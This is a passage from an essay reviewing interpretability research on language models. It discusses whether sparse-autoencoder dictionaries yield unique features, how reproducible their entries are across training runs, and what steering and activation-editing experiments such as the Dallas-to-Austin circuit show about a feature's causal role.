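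Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be *canonical*, meaning unique, complete and made of entries that have no smaller parts. They trained eight dictionaries, of 768 to 98,304 entries, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding an entry made the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activations more accurate, the entry carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information in another form, and the new entry duplicated it.

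They found entries of both sorts. In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the network could still have features of its own, just as the species missing from a short bird guide are still real.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. This second dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four on average to rebuild each direction. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent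 by chance. The parts also resembled the entries of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues conclude that entries in large dictionaries are often combinations, like "blue square".

The Einstein case is not conclusive. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Related features may also lie close together for reasons other than composition, as the months did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. A network could have a single item for Einstein whose direction points partly towards the direction for scientists because the two occur together.

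Chanin and colleagues found a more definite mistake in dictionaries. One entry in a dictionary for Gemma 2 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", even though a simple classifier can read the initial S of "short" from the same activations and the model can spell the word. The dictionary has another entry for "short", and its direction includes a component along the S direction. That component is only about a fifth as large as the main S entry's, but the "short" entry is about five times as strong when active. It therefore supplies a similar amount of S, and so has absorbed the general entry's role for that word.

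*Absorption* reduces the total strength needed, as "blue square" does. If "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and both have a value of 1, separate entries need a total strength of 2, and a merged entry needs 1.41. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four made-up features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first feature's entry switched off whenever the second was present, and the second feature's entry combined both directions. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more in larger and sparser ones.

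This makes a dictionary less reliable as a detector, but it is also evidence against the idea that the method invents its features. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" entry's contribution, the model became much less inclined to name S as the first letter. Once they had taken the S component out of that entry's direction, removing the entry made little difference. So the initial S of "short" is present in the network's activations, and the network uses it, even though the dictionary's S entry is inactive. If the list were only a product of the method, that inactivity would not be an error.

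### The same network from a different start

An autoencoder's training begins from random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired entries between the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as a match if both the reading weights and the directions overlapped by at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. That is far more overlap than chance would usually produce, since two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions rarely overlap by much more than 0.1.

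Only 42 per cent of the entries had a match. After nine runs, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. When dictionaries of about 131,000 entries were trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 per cent of their entries. Some unmatched entries had quite clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of matches, while longer training increased it, and the penalty rule produced more matches than top-k. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

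Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what distinguishes the entries that reappear across training runs from those that don't. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each entry in one dictionary, how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. About 52 per cent of entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The average entry reappeared in three runs out of four. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match.

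The unstable entries were active on 0.18 per cent of text tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for this difference, still did far less damage to the copy and to the model's predictions. Automatically written descriptions mentioned parts of words for 39 per cent of unstable entries and 11 per cent of stable ones. Stable entries more often had to do with phrases and broader meanings. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

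Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries of one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. They showed how this can happen with an artificial case of 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical entry for the 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane, so different runs produced different directions within the same plane.

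It is unclear how far this explains real networks. In GPT-2, the unstable entries effectively filled about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, and the stable ones about 80 per cent. A region that large constrains the entries much less than a plane would, so it is less striking that the region reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that every unstable entry arises this way.

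As a control, they ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its dictionaries still had entries that a language model could describe well, but the share of stable entries fell sharply. The text and method were the same and only the network's training differed, so the recurring entries in the trained model can't come from the text and method alone.

### Random directions that score well

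The entries found for an untrained network could also have good descriptions, which suggests that such descriptions are weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual evidence more widely. Its first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common.

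So a dictionary can reproduce its input fairly well even when most of its entries are wrong. The test was hard because it had one active feature for every five dimensions. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 had one active entry for every 7 to 29 dimensions, which should make recovery easier. The very good result for top-k also shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, at least when no feature was rare.

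They then compared ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 with constrained ones, whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The constrained dictionaries scored about as well on three common tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for the ordinary ones on how well a description predicts when an entry is active, 0.69 against 0.72 on whether a single entry can detect a given topic, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

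The best of the handicapped dictionaries came close, but it could still learn a lot, because it could move each direction until its overlap with its starting point fell to 0.8. An entry that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore end up with an overlap of 0.6 with it (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), not far short of the 0.7 that other researchers count as a match. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Topic detection scores hardly fell, and at one setting frozen and ordinary directions both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some entry will correlate with almost any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems fair. But the results do mean that a clear label and a good score aren't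 enough to show that an entry matches a feature of the network.

### When do the activations settle the list?

Mathematicians have studied when a set of sparse sums determines the directions that went into it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of dictionaries, reports that the directions are unique, apart from their order and scale, if the features occur in varied enough combinations and strengths and the dictionary has a suitable structure.

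The condition on structure can be stated using the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of entries that can cancel one another. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is more than 2m, no vector has two different decompositions into m or fewer entries. The nine coloured shapes have a spark of 4, since blue square plus red circle minus blue circle minus red square is zero, so they guarantee a unique decomposition only when one entry is active. The six parts can never cancel because they are at right angles.

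*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* extends such results to dictionaries of other sizes. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary of M features, and the features occur in rich enough combinations. Then no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active entries per vector. Any dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K at once, and one with the same M and K must contain the same features, possibly in a different order.

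The nine combinations describe a blue square with one active entry, where the six parts need two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply here because colour and shape always came at equal strength and no picture was both red and blue. If the network could also represent a vivid blue and a faint square, say with blue at 2 and square at 1, the "blue square" entry would no longer fit. So whether a list is unique depends partly on how varied the network's states are. The theorem strictly requires every combination of K features to occur, which is unlikely in real text, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* acknowledges that some readers may doubt the assumptions because the conclusion is so strong.

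A further theorem in the same work concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right, as all real ones are. Under suitable conditions, including the right sparsity setting, they should recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. That would explain why Korznikov and colleagues recovered mainly common features, and why the entries that came back in GPT-2 were the more frequently active ones. It also yields predictions, which the researchers tested on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries for two models that turn texts into vectors:

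- About 70 per cent of the entries in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their entries. For principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the directions of greatest variation, the figure was usually 0 and never more than 15 per cent.
- General entries sometimes vanished as dictionaries grew and then returned in still larger ones, alongside the specific entries that had replaced them.

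The last result suggests that enlarging a dictionary does more than split features. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Chanin and colleagues that larger dictionaries have more absorption. The sparsity setting may explain the difference, since absorption was worse in sparser dictionaries, but the two groups studied different models and the question remains open.

The theorems also don't fully cover the practice. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse methods can find the true features because a network trained to classify represents the underlying variables of its data up to a linear transformation, which sparse coding then undoes. But the first step assumes that the transformation can be inverted, and a linear transformation from many variables to fewer neurons has no general inverse. Shi and colleagues therefore note that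 the theorem behind this step excludes superposition.

According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers don't know whether trained dictionaries meet the structural conditions, and the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions that the theorems describe. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because it resembles what the network itself can do, so using a stronger one to get closer to the theorems' guarantees would weaken that resemblance.

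### Can several lists be correct?

Some researchers aren't worried that dictionaries disagree. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that a concept that takes up several dimensions may have several valid sets of entries, so we should expect different runs to differ. Similarly, we can divide a wind into northward and eastward parts, or into parts along and across a runway. The crosswind is still real, and pilots need to account for it.

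But nobody would call the northward part, the eastward part and the crosswind three winds. So an entry can measure something real without being a separate item. Where two runs find the same plane but divide it differently, the safest candidate for the token is the state of the whole plane. The plane's entries in either dictionary fail the test of unique decomposition, because the activations give no reason to prefer one division over the other. In GPT-2, this problem mainly affects the unstable entries, which are a minority and contribute little.

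Splitting is less of a threat. A page contains more letters than words, and both counts are right. Similarly, if one dictionary has an entry for an initial "L" and another has separate entries for the capital and the lower-case letter, the network may well represent both the general property and the specific ones. But this means we can't find out how many tokens a network has by counting entries, so a dictionary with 34 million entries is not evidence that the network has 34 million tokens.

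The activations may not determine the remaining choice, between parts and combinations. Suppose one neuron in the next layer has weights along the blue direction, so it receives 1 from anything blue, whatever its shape. Another has weights along blue plus square and a constant of −1, so after the rectifier its activation is 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle or a red square. A network with only the first type of neuron uses colours and shapes separately, while one with only the second type uses combinations. Both networks could have the same activation vectors in the earlier layer, in which case a sparse autoencoder, which works from those vectors alone, would give the same list of features for both.

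Disagreement between dictionaries shows that activations and a preference for sparsity sometimes don't settle which tokens a network has. The weights that read the activations may settle it, so the disagreement doesn't imply that the network has no tokens or that researchers can choose them as they like. Fodor and McLaughlin were right that a single vector doesn't determine its own parts, but they were too pessimistic if they thought nothing else could determine them.

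For now, the case that a particular entry belongs to the network depends heavily on whether it also appears in other runs. An entry that appears in nearly every run, in larger dictionaries and with different training texts very probably corresponds to a direction that the network's training produced. An entry found in only one run, even with a fitting label, might be one of many ways to divide a plane, or a general feature with unexplained gaps.

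## Can one feature be changed while the rest stay as they are?

A dictionary entry that reappears in nearly every training run might still be so entangled with other features that changing it would always change them too. Researchers can check this directly by stopping a network between two layers, editing the activation vector and running the later layers on the edited version. Such edits are relevant to the last two of the five tests, separate alterability and selective causal role.

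### Adding, fixing and removing

The simplest edit adds an amount a of a feature's direction w to the activation vector h, so that h becomes h + aw. Researchers call this steering when they do it to influence what a model writes.

A second kind of edit sets the strength of a dictionary entry to a chosen value. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher changes the strength of one entry, adds the entries up again and puts back whatever part of the activation vector the sparse autoencoder failed to reproduce. If French had a strength of 2 and the researcher sets it to 5, the vector gains 3 units of the French direction and is otherwise unchanged. Setting an entry's strength is therefore a form of adding, where the amount added depends on the original strength.

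A third edit removes a feature, which can be done in two ways. Suppose French has the direction (1, 0) and a value of 2, and law has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 1. The activation vector is then (2.6, 0.8). The first way is to set French's value to zero. This leaves law's contribution, (0.6, 0.8), but a dot product with the French direction still gives 0.6 because the two directions overlap. The second way is to remove everything along the French direction, which leaves (0, 0.8). The reading for French is now zero, but the reading for law is 0.64 when it should be 1, because removing every trace of French from this layer also removes part of law's contribution.

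### The side effect on other readings

Overlap causes side effects when a researcher adds a direction, too. Let v be the direction of some other feature. Its dot-product reading after the edit is

v · (h + aw) = v · h + a(v · w)

Adding *a* times *w* shifts another feature's reading by *a* times the overlap of the two directions. Replacing *w* with a different vector wouldn't solve the problem, because the new vector would have to be at right angles to all the directions that the other readings use in order to leave them unchanged. When a layer has more features than neurons, those directions normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is at right angles to them all.

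This is the same cross-talk that occurs when the network raises its value for French by an amount a. An edit of ordinary size therefore causes only interference that the network already handles. A much larger edit may cause interference that it doesn't handle.

Take the earlier case of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and suppose that every overlap is either 0.03 or −0.03 and that an active feature normally has a value of 1. Adding 1 unit of French moves every other reading by 0.03, and adding 10 units moves them by 0.3. Now suppose each reader in the next layer subtracts 0.5 from its reading and sets negative results to zero. If an inactive feature's reading rises from 0 to 0.3, the output is still 0, so the nonlinear reader removes the shift completely. But an active feature's reading changes from 1 to 0.7 or 1.3, and the output changes from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8.

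An edit is also more likely to activate inactive features than this suggests, because the shift adds to existing interference. With 20 other features active, interference alone almost never lifts an inactive feature above the cut-off of 0.5. But an edit of 10 units pushes about 5,000 inactive features up by 0.3, so they need only another 0.2 to cross the cut-off, and roughly 300 of them will. After an edit of 1 unit, only about one inactive feature will cross it.

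So features in superposition can't pass a strict test of separate alterability, which would require the other features' readings to stay exactly the same when one feature is changed. They can come close if the edits are about as large as the changes the network itself makes, but many of the best-known experiments used much larger edits.

### Steering a whole conversation

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that one dictionary entry in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, quote the model's answers to a question about its physical form. Before the edit, it said it had none because it was an artificial intelligence. After the edit, it said "I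 am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the public could talk to an altered version of the model for 24 hours.

This showed that an edit along a single direction can have a large effect that fits the entry's label. It is weaker evidence that the edit left other features alone. The altered model no longer gave a correct answer about itself, and it is hard to tell from a conversation whether this was a reasonable consequence of an overwhelming signal about the bridge or damage to other features through overlap. The label also fits only part of what the entry does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on a web forum, objects that most of the texts on which the entry is active have nothing to do with the bridge, and that the name comes from the texts on which it is most active. An edit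 at ten times the maximum is little evidence of what the entry does when it is less active.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a much larger scale and scored the damage as well as the effect. They took lists of 500 concepts from the labels of existing dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, the steered model responded to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is close to the lowest mark and is zero if any mark is zero. A response that discusses the bridge fluently but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used half the instructions to choose the best one, and scored it on the other half.

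They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score below is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Training a few extra weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.62 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
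| Average vector with the concept minus average without it | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Dictionary entry, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Dictionary entry, chosen by testing on examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Dictionary entries steered poorly, but a direction trained for steering scored over three times as high, so the table doesn't show that steering along one direction has to fail. The last two rows matter more for the five tests, because they show that an entry can detect a feature well and still be a poor way to change it. Choosing entries by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but didn't improve steering.

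Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions, whichever method they used. In the earlier layers, it eventually made the concept itself less evident too. We would expect this if large edits shift many other readings, but the model might also fail to follow instructions because the steered concept dominates everything else.

Inaccurate labels caused some of the poor scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and an entry with the wrong label will seem to do the wrong thing. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore labelled entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for entries that were active on posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches for each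 forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each entry. On several forums, these entries did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. A random sample of entries with their old labels did about as badly as before.

In the new experiments, steering was nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the response, so most of the remaining gap must have come from following instructions and from fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" for this reason. They selected the 50 best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each, so we can conclude only that some entries control what their labels describe.

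### Changing one fact about Paris

Steering experiments measure general damage. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Jing Huang and others, comes closer to the test of separate alterability because it checks whether specific related facts stay the same. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), the aim is to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak the language" with French. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to re-express the activation vectors for "Paris" and "Tokyo". They train a filter to choose which Tokyo entries replace the Paris ones, then see how the model completes various sentences. A *cause* score measures how often the intended fact changes, and an *isolation* score measures how often the other facts stay the same.

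*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports scores of 0.6 for cause and 0.65 for isolation with a new type of sparse autoencoder. Its cause score was about double that of other autoencoders with similar numbers of active entries. *RAVEL* also tested a method that is trained on examples of the desired change to learn which part of the activation vector to exchange. In one test on city facts in the model Llama 2, this method scored 73 out of 100 for cause and 51 for isolation. For changes to a city's country, the scores were 84 and 30, so the method changed the country reliably but usually changed something else as well.

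These scores fall far short of complete isolation, but a low isolation score has two possible explanations, and only one of them counts against separate tokens. The edit might have directly altered the vehicle for the language of Paris because the vehicles overlap. Or it might have altered only the vehicle for the country, and later layers then computed a language to match. Similarly, someone who became convinced that Paris was in Japan would probably change their mind about its time zone too, but this wouldn't show that the two beliefs had been one. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure the language feature in the edited layer, before later layers had processed the edit, but *RAVEL* scores only the completions.

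A high score is also inconclusive. With 320 active entries, Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random directions scored 0.78 on this benchmark, slightly better than trained directions. This is partly because the filter can combine any number of entries, so it can find a useful edit even if no single entry corresponds to the country.

Studies of removal have had mixed results too. Wu and colleagues summarise several in which dictionary entries, like other steering methods, gave more control only by reducing the model's general ability. They mention one exception. Adam Karvonen and others used dictionary entries to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches, in its code, and no other method they compared gave more control for the same damage.

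Removing an entry can also fail because the entry isn't active when it should be. In a small artificial network described by Shi and colleagues, a well-trained dictionary had 22 entries whose directions closely matched known features, but two of these were inactive whenever their feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 were inactive in this way. Setting an inactive entry to zero changes nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

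### From Dallas to Austin

A changed answer isn't enough to show a selective causal role, because other items may have contributed to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin.

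To find out, they trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses a dictionary of 30 million entries to reproduce what the model's neurons compute. They used it to draw a graph of which entries influenced which others on this prompt. They then sorted the important entries by hand into groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

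The graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so they tested it by editing the model itself. They inhibited one group at a time by fixing its entries at a negative multiple of their usual values:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas".
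- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

The first two results together are what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, because the Dallas and capital groups were both present and each affected a part of the process that the other didn't. Some of the match between the effects within the model and the graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because the editing method guarantees it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

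They then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, which is in California, and found a matching group of California entries. When they suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". The edit had replaced the intermediate step, and the last step followed from the new one. Similar replacements worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger edit.

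*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a second example, from medicine. The model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and nausea. It had features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and suggested a follow-up question that fitted that diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's first choice became a question about loss of appetite, a sign of its other candidate diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This second diagnosis had been represented all along, but it hadn't determined the question until the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features.

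Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the state-capital experiment without a dictionary, by editing ordinary neurons in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 with especially clear automatic descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six kinds of group that Lindsey and colleagues had found, and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron's activation was usually enough to make the model give the state instead of the capital. The intermediate step can therefore be found without a transcoder.

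### Which stored fact did the model use?

Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which of a network's stored propositions had caused a particular answer, though one can ask whether Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. The Dallas experiment seems to answer such a question about a network. The model presumably stores the capitals of all fifty states in its weights, and it used the one for Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it used the one for California.

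However, the edits changed activations, not stored facts. They show that an active representation of Texas helped produce the answer, and from this we infer that the model used a stored link between Texas and Austin. Testing that link directly would require changing it in the weights. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about what the model was representing at the time than about how it stores facts.

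But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using both the two-step route and the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues say that parallel routes are "the rule, not the exception". For instance, when the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one route depends on Jordan and another favours sports because the prompt contains the word "sport".

Parallel routes make interventions harder to interpret. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 to the score for Austin, the shortcut adds 1, and the best rival answer scores 2. Removing the Texas route changes the answer and removing the shortcut doesn't, although both contributed. If each route adds 3, removing either one leaves Austin ahead, so removing them separately would suggest that neither mattered. But if the researcher sets the Texas route to the negative of its usual value, as in the inhibition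 experiments, it contributes −3, Austin's total falls to 0, and the answer changes. Inhibition can therefore make a route look necessary when the model would give the same answer without it.

The question still makes sense. A researcher can distinguish the two routes and edit one without editing the other, and it would be correct to say that the model reached "Austin" partly by way of Texas. But we can no longer expect that there will usually be a single item to name, so it would be better to ask how much each item contributed.

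The part of the activations that the transcoder fails to reproduce is a more serious problem. Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" to their graphs to stand for this part, but nobody can say what the nodes represent. Shi and colleagues report that, in related work on an 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence in the graphs, weighted by strength, passed through such nodes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successful cases.

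But the size of a remainder doesn't show how much it matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on another proprietary model in which researchers split the vector for a concept into two parts. The first part was a sum of 16 directions and typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared in the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the second part instead.

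These methods are better at showing that an item was active than at showing that it was idle. If replacing Texas with California changes the answer to Sacramento, then the edited entries had an effect, whatever else contributed to the answer. But if the entries for a fact are inactive, the fact may still have been active in the remainder, or in another entry that has taken over its role. To settle a case like Clouseau's, we would need to show that one item was active and that another was idle.

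### Unnatural states and experimenters' handles

One objection to all these experiments is that they put a network into states it never enters on its own. The Golden Gate edit set a feature to ten times its normal maximum. Inhibition gives negative values to entries that are never negative in normal use. Arora and colleagues point out that even setting a neuron to zero can produce an unusual combination of activations, and in most of their tests they set unwanted neurons to their average values instead. What a network does in such states may not show what it does normally.

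The objection is fair for steering at high strengths, where falling scores for following instructions are a sign of damage. It is weaker against the replacement experiments. A disrupted network could give almost any answer, so it would be an odd coincidence if disruption produced Sacramento when the edit was about California and suitable answers for other places too. Researchers can also compare constructed states with natural ones, and when Zhang and McCoy exchanged a sentence's subject, the two had almost the same effects.

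A subtler objection is that an edit can succeed even if the edited direction isn't one of the network's own units. Someone can turn the heating off by holding a lighter under the thermostat, but the lighter isn't part of the thermostat. In the same way, a direction that points partly towards several real features will have a sensible effect when a researcher adds enough of it. The good scores of nearly random directions show that this happens, as does the fact that researchers can get a steering direction by subtracting one average activation from another.

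Beckmann and Queloz disagree. They argue that the Golden Gate entry is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits", since the model's answers respond to it so readily. That evidence seems insufficient. It shows that the later layers are sensitive to the direction when a researcher manipulates it, but not that they rely on it when the model discusses the bridge normally. Still, if manipulating a direction reliably changes one thing and not others, something in the network must already distinguish that thing, although the direction may not line up with it exactly.

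Checking more than the final output helps show what an edited direction does in the model. Lindsey and colleagues named their groups before measuring the effects of the edits, and the resulting changes inside the model mostly matched the predictions from their graph. Some edits also worked only at a particular position in the text. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, entries for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing those entries and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the word at the end of the second line, but the same edit at any other position had no effect. The edit worked only where the model itself had used the direction, which would be surprising if the direction were only a means for us to control the output.

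However, these experiments support claims about groups of entries more than about single ones. The researchers grouped the Texas entries by hand and suppressed them all together. The model's representation of Texas, which may consist of many entries, passes the test of selective causal role. A claim about the group is probably safer anyway, because individual entries vary between training runs.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more broadly that internal methods are "too fragile" to show whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. One reason is that the results depend on the concepts researchers bring with them. In studies of a network trained on the board game Othello, looking for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from looking for "mine" and "yours". Another reason is that methods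 focused on isolated states leave out the context, which often distinguishes one mental state from another. For example, a lawyer may accept a client's story for a trial without believing it, and we find out whether the lawyer believes it by watching them in other situations. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation and use internal methods in support.

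They borrow this argument from neuroscience. One of their examples is a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish, until they watched fish hunting and realised that prey produces much narrower signals. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The example supports using behaviour as a guide, but it also shows how much an internal experiment can reveal once researchers know what to look for.

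Most of the complaint concerns whether a state is a belief, which is a separate question from whether it can change on its own. But the point about context applies here too. One of the Texas entries in the Dallas experiment was active mainly on texts about Texas law and government. Its connection to law and government hardly mattered for naming a state capital, so suppressing the entry seemed to change only one item. The same edit might have removed much more on a question about Texas courts.

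## Must a token be a single direction?

In the Dallas experiment, a group of entries for Texas, not a single entry, had the selective causal role. Some features seem to need several directions because of their shape. For example, language models place the days of the week in order around a circle, which requires two dimensions.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer uses two neurons for the day of the week and spaces the days evenly around a circle.

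| Day | First neuron | Second neuron | Reading along Wednesday's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.90 |

The last column shows how close each day is to Wednesday, but not on which side, so Tuesday and Thursday have the same reading. At a fixed strength, the second neuron has a different value for each day, but strengths vary, so that value alone isn't enough to identify the day. For example, Tuesday at a strength of 1.25 gives the second neuron a value of about 0.97, the same as Wednesday at a strength of 1. The two neurons together identify the day at any strength, because the day depends only on the angle.

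A circle also makes calendar arithmetic easy. Moving two days forward means turning the circle by about 103 degrees, which takes one fixed set of weights:

- new first value = −0.22 × first − 0.97 × second
- new second value = 0.97 × first − 0.22 × second

Adding two days to Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), gives (1, 0), which is Monday. If the network instead numbered the days from 1 to 7 along a line, adding two to Saturday would give 8, and the network would need another step to turn 8 into 1, for Monday.

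### One feature or two?

We could still describe the circle as two features, one for each neuron. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that rules this out. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
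- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and one of these cases needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own axis.

A feature that doesn't split in either way is *irreducible*. The two neurons of the circle aren't independent, since if the first value is 0.62, the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78. The mixture condition is less clear-cut. Taken strictly, it would make seven exact points reducible, because any two of them lie on a line and so form a case that needs only one dimension.

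Engels and colleagues therefore use two measures that come in degrees. One is the minimum information that the two parts share across all rotations. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the parts shared at least 0.95 bits under every rotation, and the best band held 47.5 per cent of the points. By these measures, the circle is less reducible than most of the candidates they examined, but the measures don't give a sharp boundary between reducible and irreducible features.

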